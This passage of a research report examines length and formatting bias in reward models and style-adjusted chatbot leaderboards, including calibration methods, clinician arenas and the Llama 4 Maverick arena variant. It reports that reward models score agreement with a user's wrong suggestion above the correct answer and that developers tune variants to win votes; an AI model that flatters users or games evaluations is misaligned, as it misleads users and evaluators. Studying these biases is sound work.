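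| Length in words | Reward | Expected reward at that length | Calibrated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 | 1.35 | −0.35 |
| 200 | 2.6 | 1.89 | +0.71 |
| 300 | 2.0 | 2.40 | −0.40 |
| 400 | 2.8 | 3.04 | −0.24 |
| 500 | 4.0 | 3.78 | +0.22 |

For the 300-word answer, d is 200. The answer itself gets a weight of 1, the 200- and 400-word answers get 0.67, and the other two get 0. Because these weights are symmetric, the line's height at 300 words is simply the weighted average:

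(0.67 × 2.6 + 1 × 2.0 + 0.67 × 2.8) / 2.34 = 2.40

To create training pairs for DPO, Huang and colleagues take the answers with the highest and lowest rewards out of five. Without calibration, the 500-word answer here would be the preferred one and the 100-word answer the rejected one, which teaches the model to write more. With calibration, the 200-word answer is preferred to the 300-word one. (The full method also refits the lines several times, giving less weight to outliers. It takes about 30 seconds for 300,000 answers.)

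Huang and colleagues tested 33 reward models from 2024 or earlier on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. Accuracy rose by an average of 3.11 points when they applied a simple length penalty and then the regression. The regression alone added 2.93 points and the penalty alone 2.18. At worst, the regression lowered accuracy by about one point.

Part of this gain probably comes from the benchmark. Always choosing the shorter answer scores 60% on RewardBench, and 90% on its hardest chat questions, so lowering the rewards of long answers raises the score even if it removes no bias. Huang and colleagues in fact got the largest gain from regression, 3.14 points, when they subtracted 1.4 times the estimated bias. A multiplier below 1 would preserve some of the reward for length, which suits prompts that need detailed answers.

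Calibrating for headings, lists and bold type added 1.86 points. Calibrating for these and length together added 2.58, less than for length alone.

The method also improved DPO. With Llama 3 8B and the reward model FsfairX, ordinary DPO lengthened the average answer from 1,967 characters to 2,404, while DPO with calibrated rewards shortened it to 1,867. Calibration raised the length-controlled win rate from 41.8% to 51.4%, but that metric makes a similar correction for length. On eight other benchmarks, which give more independent evidence, the average score fell from 62.7 before DPO to 60.5 after ordinary DPO and to 61.9 after DPO with calibrated rewards.

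In a newer test, *One Bias After Another* found that calibration reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when answers to all prompts were pooled. But calibration did not reduce it among answers to the same prompt, where the average was 0.10 before and 0.12 after. This is a weakness because developers often use reward models for *best-of-N* selection, in which a language model writes N answers to one prompt and the reward model picks one. When reward models chose among 64 answers to each mathematics question, calibration lowered their accuracy from 62.1% to 61.2%.

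If essay requests attract long answers and high rewards, the average reward pooled across prompts rises with length even when length makes no difference within any one prompt. Subtracting that average then penalises the longer answers to every prompt. Fitting the curve of reward against length to differences between answers to the same prompt should avoid this.

### Adding a length penalty to DPO

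Park and colleagues put the correction in the last stage, when the language model itself is being trained. They subtract α for each token from the reward and then derive the corresponding DPO loss. With a length penalty, the best model satisfies

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × e^((reward − α × length)/β)

Solving for the reward gives

reward = implicit reward + α × length + a constant for the prompt

Inserting this into the Bradley–Terry formula cancels the constant, and the loss for one pair becomes

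−ln σ(difference in implicit reward + α × difference in length)

Both differences are the preferred answer's value minus the rejected answer's. Like the length term in a style-adjusted ranking, the α term accounts for part of the preference so that the implicit reward doesn't have to. But the developer chooses α instead of estimating it from the votes.

At the start of training, the implicit rewards are zero, so ordinary DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5. With α = 0.01, a pair whose preferred answer is 100 tokens longer gets a weight of 0.27, and one whose preferred answer is 100 tokens shorter gets 0.73. The model learns more from pairs in which people chose the shorter answer.

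The penalty shortened answers considerably. Win rates, as judged by GPT-4, rose slightly for dialogue and fell slightly for summaries, but neither change was statistically significant. The lack of a clear loss is reassuring because GPT-4 tends to favour long answers. When Park and colleagues compared models whose answers had the same average length, the penalty improved win rates by almost 20% for dialogue and almost 15% for summaries. Ordinary DPO reached its best win rate within the first tenth of an epoch (one pass through the data), when its answers were already almost twice as long as before. With the penalty, the win rate kept improving for two epochs.

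These results are from 2024 and cover a single model with 2.8 billion parameters. The same α applies to every prompt, regardless of how long the answer should be. The right α also depends on the scale of the rewards. Huang and colleagues subtracted 0.001 per character from the scores of existing reward models, but the penalty had no effect on their comparisons with Eurus-RM-7B, whose scores run into the hundreds.

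### Intervening inside the reward model

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, change the reward model's internal calculation while it scores an answer. Their method has three steps:

1. Run the reward model on 500 examples and record the activation of every neuron, or internal unit.
2. For each of five style features, find the neurons whose activations have the strongest positive and negative correlations with it. The features are length, paragraph breaks, words shared with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold type.
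3. When scoring a new answer, replace the activations of those neurons with their median values.

Shinoda and colleagues describe the result as a controlled direct effect, with the neurons as the mediator. The method would remove style and nothing else only if the selected neurons carried all the information about style and none about substance. Correlation doesn't establish either condition, since a neuron that responds to worked steps will also correlate with length.

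They compared the method with a length penalty and with Huang and colleagues' regression on RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model prefers a correct answer to an incorrect one. The table shows accuracy in percent for two reward models, GRM and FsfairX:

| Reward model and correction | Correct answer has more elaborate style | Similar style | Correct answer has plainer style |
|---|---|---|---|
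| GRM, none | 86.7 | 71.5 | 45.7 |
| GRM, length penalty | 84.0 | 71.6 | 51.3 |
| GRM, regression | 69.5 | 70.2 | 67.0 |
| GRM, neurons | 86.2 | 71.9 | 47.6 |
| FsfairX, none | 88.4 | 75.7 | 49.8 |
| FsfairX, length penalty | 82.4 | 77.1 | 59.6 |
| FsfairX, regression | 59.6 | 74.1 | 80.1 |
| FsfairX, neurons | 89.0 | 75.7 | 49.0 |

Shinoda and colleagues count the older methods' lower accuracy in the first column as a drawback, which seems too harsh for GRM. Regression makes GRM's accuracy almost equal across the three columns, as one would expect if style no longer mattered. The accuracy it lost in the first column had come mostly from choosing the more elaborate answer. For FsfairX, regression overcorrects and creates a strong preference for plain answers.

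The neuron method reduces accuracy only slightly, but it also removes little bias. When FsfairX labelled pairs for DPO, it chose the longer answer 63.2% of the time without the intervention and 63.4% with it. For GRM, the share fell from 54.9% to 51.7%. The intervention changed 1.7% of GRM's neurons, compared with less than 0.1% of FsfairX's.

After DPO with FsfairX's labels, Llama 3's length-controlled win rate was 37.8% without a correction, 39.5% with the neuron method and 43.1% with regression. Its raw win rates were 49.7%, 51.2% and 47.1%, respectively. The small gains from the neuron method probably have little to do with length, because the method did not change FsfairX's preference for longer answers.

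### What changes with scale

Larger models and more data may reduce the reliance on style without a special correction. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, trained preference models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, using users' votes as the preferences. To separate style from content in the evaluation, they predict each test preference from

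log-odds = a × (difference in reward) + style terms

where the style terms cover length, lists, headings and bold type. They then compare how well this formula predicts preferences with and without the style terms.

On labels from GPT-4 and votes from Chatbot Arena, the style terms improved the predictions considerably, and the improvement grew with model size and training data. The larger models' rewards depended less on style, so the style terms added more information. The greater improvement therefore doesn't mean that the larger models were more biased. On labels from trained annotators who followed detailed guidelines, the style terms made almost no difference.

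Training records show that the models initially agreed with users in 82% of the pairs where the preferred answer was longer and 57% of those where it was shorter. With more data, the second figure rose while the first stayed about the same. In best-of-256 selection, the models also chose shorter answers as training continued, and the 72-billion-parameter model chose shorter answers than the 7-billion-parameter one.

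A developer who compares reward models by their agreement with raw votes may therefore underrate one that depends less on style. When the style terms were included, the largest model predicted Arena votes better than the 7-billion-parameter one, a difference that was hard to see without them. But more training data still didn't improve these predictions, and Wang and colleagues can't fully explain why.

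### Biases in recent reward models

*One Bias After Another* tested four recent reward models and an older one, DeBERTa. Each had to choose between correct and incorrect answers to school mathematics questions. The correct answers were either concise, averaging 171 words, or verbose rewrites averaging 477. The incorrect answers averaged 184 words.

To remove the length bias, the researchers average the model's internal representations of verbose answers, subtract the average for concise ones, and scale the difference to a direction p of length 1. They then replace the representation h of each new answer with

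h − (p · h)p

This removes whatever part of h lies along p. The table shows accuracy in percent:

| Reward model | Concise, before | Verbose, before | Concise, after | Verbose, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | 45.8 | 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen 0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 78.9 | 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen 8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 84.5 | 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama 8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 81.9 | 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama 8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 75.3 | 69.8 |

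DeBERTa's 83.7% came almost entirely from its preference for length, without which it does no better than guessing. The four newer models are biased toward shorter answers, probably because their developers chose training data that discouraged wordiness. A further length penalty would strengthen that bias. The verbose answers may deserve some of their low scores, though, since they are rewrites by a small language model that may have added mistakes.

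Removing the direction narrowed the gap for all five models. Average accuracy on RewardBench2, a broader test, fell from 70.1% to 69.3%, and the largest loss was about two points. In the best-of-64 test on mathematics questions, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, although nearly all the gain came from DeBERTa.

Other biases remain in the newer models. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to a correct answer lowered the five models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 points. All five also favoured answers in certain positions in a list. The same kind of correction greatly reduced the penalty for uncertainty and partly reduced the position bias.

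The method didn't work for agreement with the user. On questions that each reward model answered correctly when the user expressed no opinion, the models scored agreement with a wrong suggestion higher than the correct answer between 24% and 63% of the time. Removing the "agreement" direction also removed useful agreement. On mathematics questions that the AllenAI model had got wrong, its acceptance of correct suggestions fell from 96% to 28%. On those it had got right, its acceptance of wrong suggestions rose from 76% to 89%.

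*One Bias After Another* also found that rewards correlate with how closely an answer resembles the writing of particular language models. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but those for resemblance to Qwen2.5 7B were positive for all five reward models and ranged from 0.18 to 0.37. The paper treats this as a bias towards familiar styles. However, the analysis doesn't control for answer quality, so part of the correlation could arise because text that resembles Qwen2.5's is better.

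## Testing adjusted rankings against independent measures of quality

Developers can test a corrected reward model on pairs of answers where they already know which one is right. Analysts seldom test style-adjusted rankings this way. In August 2024 LMSYS presented style control as "a way of separating the effect of writing style from the content", and noted that the ranking changed in line with users' impressions of Claude and GPT-4o-mini. But controlling for any attribute that affects votes will change a ranking. An analyst can conclude that the adjusted ranking tracks helpfulness better than the raw one only by showing that it agrees more closely with a measure of helpfulness that style doesn't influence.

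### Why agreement with another arena or an LLM judge is weak evidence

Suppose that raw ratings are the sum of substance and stylistic appeal, that the two are unrelated and vary equally among models, and that an adjustment removes stylistic appeal perfectly. The raw ratings then have a correlation of 0.71 with an exam that measures only substance, and the adjusted ratings have a correlation of 1. With a second arena whose voters have the same tastes, the two correlations are reversed, so the perfect adjustment appears to make the ratings worse. If the second arena also uses style control, the adjusted ratings will match it better, but this would happen even if both arenas made the same error.

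LLM judges often share voters' tastes. Length control raised AlpacaEval's correlation with Chatbot Arena to 0.98, but this brought its rankings closer to those of voters who also favour longer answers.

*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) compared the scores of eight leading models on four evaluations. Scores on LiveBench and HELM, which mark answers against a key, had a correlation of 0.94. Scores on the two preference-based evaluations, Chatbot Arena and Arena-Hard (500 arena prompts with an LLM judge), had a correlation of 0.81. Correlations between the two kinds of evaluation ranged from 0.40 to 0.68. Shared tastes between arena voters and the LLM judge would produce this pattern, but eight models are very few (the 95% interval for the 0.81 runs from about 0.25 to 0.96), and the evaluations also cover different subjects.

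Feuer and colleagues also asked four judges to score Arena-Hard answers overall and for style, completeness, correctness, safety and conciseness. Across models, the overall score had an average correlation of 0.999 with style and 0.881 with correctness. A halo effect could produce the same pattern, so this doesn't prove that style drove the verdicts.

Their experiment is better evidence. They altered all the answers of one model and recorded how much its score from GPT-4o mini fell:

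| Change to the answers | Fall in score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Text compressed as much as possible | 63% |
| Obnoxious, sarcastic tone | 96% |

The changes differ in size, since the sarcasm ran through the whole answer while the factual error affected one claim. Heavy compression can also remove content. But a judge that deducts only 13% when every answer contains an important error is a poor measure of correctness.

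Feuer and colleagues assembled SOS-Bench to measure substance separately from style. It combines 19 existing tests of knowledge, instruction following and safety, with 152,380 questions in total. They then compared small Llama 3 models before and after preference training with DPO. In the most striking case, the Arena-Hard judge's score rose from 18.0 to 40.8, while the knowledge score fell from 23.6 to 21.8. Safety rose from 43.9 to 48.9, so the training did improve the model in some respects, though much less than the judge's score suggests. They didn't test whether adjusting for style would bring the judge's scores closer to the SOS-Bench results.

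### The Compar:IA comparison

Zilinskas and colleagues did make that comparison for human votes. They started from 137,293 decisive French-language votes on Compar:IA and fitted a raw ranking of 116 models, a ranking adjusted for formatting, and one adjusted for formatting, length and language together. The coefficients changed a great deal as they added attributes. The table gives the change in the odds of winning for one standard deviation more of each feature:

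| Attribute | On its own | With the other formatting | With length and language as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold type | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |

The advantage of bold type falls from 42 rating points to 30 and then to 18. The last column uses 127,092 votes and caps extreme values. On the same votes, the estimate for bold type falls from 20.4% to 11.0%, so the added attributes account for the drop. Adding a measure of completeness might reduce the 11.0% further.

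The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places, Mistral Large fell 33 and GPT-5.3 rose 43. Yet the raw and fully adjusted ratings had a correlation of 0.931. When many models have nearly equal ratings, they can move many places even if the correlation is high, so the correlation is a poor summary of how much an adjustment matters.

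The size of the rating changes doesn't validate the adjustment for formatting. The changes had a correlation of −0.98 with how heavily each model formats its answers, but the arithmetic of the adjustment guarantees this whether voters were rewarding decoration or clear organisation.

Compar:IA applies style control by default. On 27 July 2026, switching it on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. Many people would find the adjusted order more believable, but Zilinskas and colleagues point out that this expectation comes from other evaluations and prior beliefs. The adjustment can also move rankings further from benchmark results. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 155 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of benchmark performance, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scores 140. Yet Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked ten places below Gemini 2.5 Flash before the adjustment and 15 places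 below it afterward.

For a systematic test, Zilinskas and colleagues matched the models to seven benchmarks that don't use arena votes. They calculated the rank correlation of each benchmark with all three rankings, always on the same models, and resampled the models 10,000 times to get intervals for the changes. The brackets contain 95% intervals:

| Benchmark | Models | Raw correlation | Change after adjusting for formatting | Change after full adjustment |
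|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | −0.014 (−0.079 to 0.054) | −0.081 (−0.199 to 0.005) |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 32 | 0.753 | −0.011 (−0.063 to 0.035) | −0.088 (−0.223 to 0.011) |
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 17 | 0.419 | −0.142 (−0.485 to 0.097) | −0.061 (−0.412 to 0.272) |
| FrontierMath | 13 | 0.699 | −0.044 (−0.223 to 0.000) | −0.165 (−0.527 to 0.035) |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 12 | 0.413 | −0.014 (−0.149 to 0.073) | −0.077 (−0.364 to 0.022) |
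| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 10 | 0.537 | −0.049 (−0.367 to 0.209) | −0.235 (−0.806 to 0.182) |
| Aider Polyglot (coding) | 10 | 0.382 | −0.036 (−0.314 to 0.199) | +0.158 (−0.192 to 0.549) |

Adjustment did not improve agreement with capability. Thirteen of the 14 changes are negative, but they aren't independent, because the benchmarks share models and the two adjustments share votes. Every interval includes zero, although zero is at the very edge of the FrontierMath interval.

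The intervals for the Epoch index are the most informative. Adjusting for formatting could have raised the correlation by as much as 0.05 without this test detecting it. The interval for the full adjustment runs from a loss of 0.2 to a gain of only about 0.005, which is somewhat better evidence that adjusting for many attributes at once doesn't help. The test doesn't cover GPT-5.3 or Mistral Medium, which moved a long way on the live leaderboard, because neither has a matching entry in the index.

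Zilinskas and colleagues also compared their rankings with LMArena's. Adjusting for formatting raised the correlation with LMArena's raw rankings by only 0.008 overall and 0.017 for French. It raised the correlation with LMArena's style-controlled rankings by 0.040 and 0.072. Again, all the intervals include zero. An analyst who had looked only at the style-controlled rankings might still have reported that the adjustment worked, even though a shared method could explain the larger gains.

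### Are capability benchmarks the right yardstick?

Bold type doesn't affect a score based on a multiple-choice key or a program's test suite, so these benchmarks are free from style, but it is less clear that they measure helpfulness. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report in *compar:IA* that the site serves the general public without requiring an account, and that schools and universities use it widely. An analysis of its prompts found that people mainly want to learn something, get advice, produce text or look up information. A pupil who asks how vaccines work needs a correct explanation at the right level, and a model's score on research mathematics is only loosely related to its ability to give one. A small fall in the correlation with FrontierMath might therefore do these users no harm. Science questions such as those in GPQA are somewhat closer to their needs, but they still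 don't test whether a reader understands the answer.

The comparison also depends on which models exist. Suppose raw ratings are the sum of three parts with equal variance: capability, tastes unrelated to capability, and a pure bias toward formatting. If the amount of formatting has a correlation of 0.6 with capability, because the strongest developers also train their models to format heavily, the raw ratings have a correlation of 0.78 with capability. Removing all of the bias lowers that correlation to 0.71, because formatting was a clue to capability.

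Something like this may be happening on Compar:IA. Average formatting correlates at 0.60 with the raw ratings and 0.46 with the adjusted ones, although both come from the same votes and can't separate capability from taste. If so, the raw ranking is the better predictor of current models' test scores, but it would lose that advantage once developers of weak models also began to format heavily. A reader who wants the best guess about today's models could reasonably choose the raw ranking, while one who wants a ranking that is hard to manipulate could choose the adjusted one.

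A more suitable measure of quality would use prompts typical of the arena's users. Graders could check plain-text versions of the answers against a list of necessary points, or researchers could test what people know or can do after reading an answer. The measure would also need to cover more models. With 38 models, the interval for the Epoch index extends about 0.067 in each direction, and narrowing that to 0.03 would take about 190 models.

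### Clinicians as voters

Experts should notice more errors than the public does, so their votes look like a better standard. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an arena open only to clinicians. By 1 November 2025, the arena had collected 1,571 preferences among 12 models from 357 users. These users took their time, spending a median of 55 seconds on each comparison.

Ratings with and without style terms had a correlation of 0.96, and Wu and colleagues conclude that the ranking is stable, but the Compar:IA results show that a high correlation alone can't establish stability. In Wu and colleagues' ranking, the adjustment lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking by 46 points, from first place to third, and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 50. The 95% intervals extend about 50 points or more in each direction for most models, so the order near the top is uncertain with or without the adjustment.

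The coefficients are odd. One standard deviation of extra bold type added 0.631 to the log-odds of winning, or 110 rating points, while extra lists subtracted 0.399, or 69 points. Length had no detectable effect. Clinicians may dislike lists, but the result could also come from how Wu and colleagues count them. They count every hyphen or asterisk followed by a space as a list item. Bold phrases end in asterisks, often followed by a space, so if the program works exactly as they describe, many bold phrases also count as list items. In that case, the combined effect of bold type and lists (0.232, or about 40 points) is more reliable than either coefficient.

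*MedArena* shows that a standard adjustment can reorder the leading models even when all the voters are clinicians. It can't show which order is better, because nobody checked the answers independently. The clinicians gave reasons for 153 votes, citing depth and detail in about a third and accuracy in about a fifth. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that voters may favour persuasive but wrong answers.

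### Preference beside clinical safety

For *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) collected 26,804 blind pairwise votes from more than 700 clinicians, who also scored answers from −2 to +2 on harmlessness, accuracy and other criteria. They count a score of −1 or lower as a clinically meaningful failure.

The most preferred model, gpt-oss-120b, failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings. DeepSeek-Chat, in third place, failed in 5.0%, and Llama 3.3 70B, second from last, in 6.8%. Across the 12 models with published figures, the correlation between preference rank and harmlessness failures was only about 0.1. But the models were not all tested on the same cases, and some had to interpret electrocardiogram images, which produced very high failure rates. Among the seven models with no image tasks, the more preferred ones tended to have lower average accuracy scores (a rank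 correlation of −0.82). This is worrying, but seven models is a very small sample, and even they answered different sets of questions.

The individual votes give a cleaner comparison and a more reassuring one. In about 5,160 comparisons, the same clinician voted and scored both answers:

| Score of the chosen answer against the rejected one | Accuracy | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | 61.0% | 54.0% |
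| Equal | 36.9% | 42.0% |
| Lower | 2.1% | 4.0% |

When clinicians in Elhassan and colleagues' study gave two answers different scores, they voted for the more accurate answer 97% of the time and the less harmful one 93% of the time. The paper emphasises that 39% to 46% of votes, depending on the criterion, carry no positive signal about safety, but in nearly all of those votes the clinician had given both answers the same score. A halo effect may inflate the agreement between votes and scores, because the same clinician gave both. Scores from a second clinician who hadn't voted would be a fairer test.

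Their paper also reports that "surface" features (length, clarity and completeness) explain slightly more of the votes than safety (accuracy and harmlessness). The surface features have a pseudo-R² of 0.588 and the safety features 0.551, where pseudo-R² measures how far a regression improves on guessing. But completeness is a matter of substance, and clarity partly is, so the comparison doesn't separate style from substance. The two groups also overlap heavily in what they explain. All the features together reach only 0.731, so adding the surface features to the safety features raises the pseudo-R² by 0.18, and adding the safety features to the surface features raises it by 0.14.

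The result most relevant to style adjustment is that models' preference scores had a correlation of 0.62 with accuracy among short answers, but 0.01 among long ones. Differences in the cases may explain some of this gap. But if clinicians find errors harder to spot in long answers, subtracting an average reward for length wouldn't help distinguish accurate long answers from inaccurate ones, because the votes would lack that information.

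Elhassan and colleagues built a "safety-adjusted" ranking, rather than a style-adjusted one, by reversing each vote in which the rejected answer had the higher score for accuracy or harmlessness. The same scores can't be used to test that ranking, because it was built to agree with them. With these data, a researcher could fit raw and style-adjusted rankings to some of the cases and compare both with accuracy scores from other clinicians on the rest. This would come closer to the right standard than anything available so far.

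### The arena version of Llama 4 Maverick

All of these comparisons treat the models as fixed, but developers can also tune models to win votes. In April 2025, Meta released its open model Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena. *Llama 4*, by the programmer Willison, reproduces the launch announcement, which attributed that score to an "experimental chat version". That version ranked second, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, but users soon noticed that the released model lacked its expressive, emoji-filled answers, as Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* recounts. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), it said that Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

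Style control, which was already available but not yet the default, moved the experimental version from second place to fifth, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*. The released version entered the unadjusted ranking in 32nd place. Arena's *Sentiment Control* reports that the experimental version fell further once Arena added tone and emoji to the regression, so its coefficient under the first adjustment had still included some of the appeal of its style.

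Style may not explain all of the gap between the two versions. The experimental version might have been better at ordinary conversation in ways that users value. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks the released version 15th of 101 models on its capabilities index at the time of release, but that ranking doesn't apply to the experimental version. A developer's choice of which version to submit can matter far more than the usual adjustment for length and formatting.

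### The Leaderboard Illusion and the arena's reply

Three weeks after the Maverick release, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the arena before the Llama 4 launch. Their audit covered about 2 million battles. They argue that a few large companies could test many variants, publish only the best result and collect far more data than others. By their estimate, Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all arena data, while 83 open-weight models together received less than 30%. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

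LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that any developer could test as many variants as its capacity allowed, and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. The two sides also disagree about how much selection raises a score. Singh and colleagues' simulations suggest a gain of about 100 points for ten variants in one place, but only about 50 for 20 variants in another. LMArena objects that these figures depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much variants differ. It estimates that 50 tests with 3,000 votes would raise a score by about 11 points, and that this gain would fade as new votes arrive.

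LMArena's figure is reasonable if luck is the only factor. A rating from 3,000 decisive votes against evenly matched opponents has a standard error of about 6 points. The highest-rated of 50 identical models would on average score about 2.25 standard errors too high, or 14 points. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model and got ratings of 1069 and 1052, a difference that is also within the normal range of error.

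But real variants differ, and new votes don't remove a variant's real advantage in pleasing voters. LMArena says that any larger gain must come from "substantial model improvements" and that helping developers find their best models is a good thing. That is true if "best" means most popular, but for readers who treat the ranking as a measure of substance, it depends on why voters prefer the winning variant.

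### Does adjustment remove the incentive or move it?

Suppose a developer makes 27 variants whose ratings differ for three unrelated reasons. Substance varies with a standard deviation of 10 rating points, measured style with 20, and unmeasured style, such as warmth or humour, also with 20. The developer tests them all with enough votes to make luck negligible and releases the one with the highest score. The best of 27 is about two standard deviations above the average, which gives the following expected gains in rating points:

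| Source of the gain | Selecting on the raw score | Selecting on a perfectly adjusted score |
|---|---|---|
| Substance | 7 | 9 |
| Measured style | 27 | 0 |
| Unmeasured style | 27 | 36 |
| Gain in the published score | 60 | 45 |

The adjustment removes the reward for measured style, so the developer selects slightly more for substance but also more for unmeasured style, which now makes up 80% of the published gain. Adding tone and emoji to the list of measured features shifts selection again, toward whatever style is still unmeasured. The additions are still worthwhile if the list covers the easiest and most irritating tricks, but it will always lag behind what developers discover.

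An imperfect coefficient also gives developers an incentive to change a model's style. In the earlier example of models A and B, the regression estimated the effect of length at 0.524 in log-odds when the true effect was 0.124, because longer answers were more complete. If A's developer cuts one unit of pure padding, A's unadjusted rating falls by 0.124, but the adjustment subtracts 0.524 less, so its adjusted rating rises by 0.4, or 69 points. This incentive benefits readers, who get less padding. For an attribute such as citations or vocabulary variety, the same mechanism could reward a developer for removing something useful.

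Developers can also train on arena data directly. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on three data mixtures containing 0%, 30% and 70% arena data. Across these mixtures, its win rate against Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9%, while its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, was 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. LMArena rightly objects that an LLM judge decided those wins, so the experiment doesn't measure the gain in human votes. Nor does it show that the gain came from style, since the model may have become better at handling the kinds of requests arena users make, without learning new facts. Testing that would take new prompts of the same kind and graders who can't see the formatting.

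Singh and colleagues recommend publishing the scores of all private variants and limiting how many each developer can test at once, for example to three. LMArena instead promised that if a developer tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes after release. New votes correct for luck, but publishing every variant would do more to reveal selection for style, because readers could see which features the winning version had and the others lacked.

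### A checklist for a published adjusted ranking

1. Does the publisher say whether the score estimates popularity, appeal at equal style or correctness?
2. Can readers see the raw ranking beside the adjusted one? Zilinskas and colleagues recommend this because the difference shows how much a model's position depends on the measured attributes.
3. How does the program count each attribute? Look for code comments that count as headings, hidden reasoning that counts as length, and bold marks that count as list items.
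4. Does each model sometimes write less than its opponents and sometimes more, so that its adjusted rating isn't an extrapolation?
5. Does the result survive reasonable changes to the regression, such as another formula for length, another set of attributes or separate coefficients for different tasks?
6. Do the intervals allow for several votes from the same user, and are they narrow enough to separate the models in question?
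7. How strong would missing substance, such as completeness, or missing style, such as warmth, have to be to reverse the result?
8. Has anyone compared both rankings with an outside measure, using the same models and giving an interval for the *difference* in agreement? A high correlation for the adjusted ranking alone is not enough.
9. Is the outside measure free of the influence of style, close to what the voters ask for, and separate from the data used to build the ranking? Another arena or an LLM judge usually fails the first of these conditions.
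10. Is the ranked model the one that people can actually use? Check how many private variants the developer tested, and whether the rating includes enough votes collected after the developer chose the winner.
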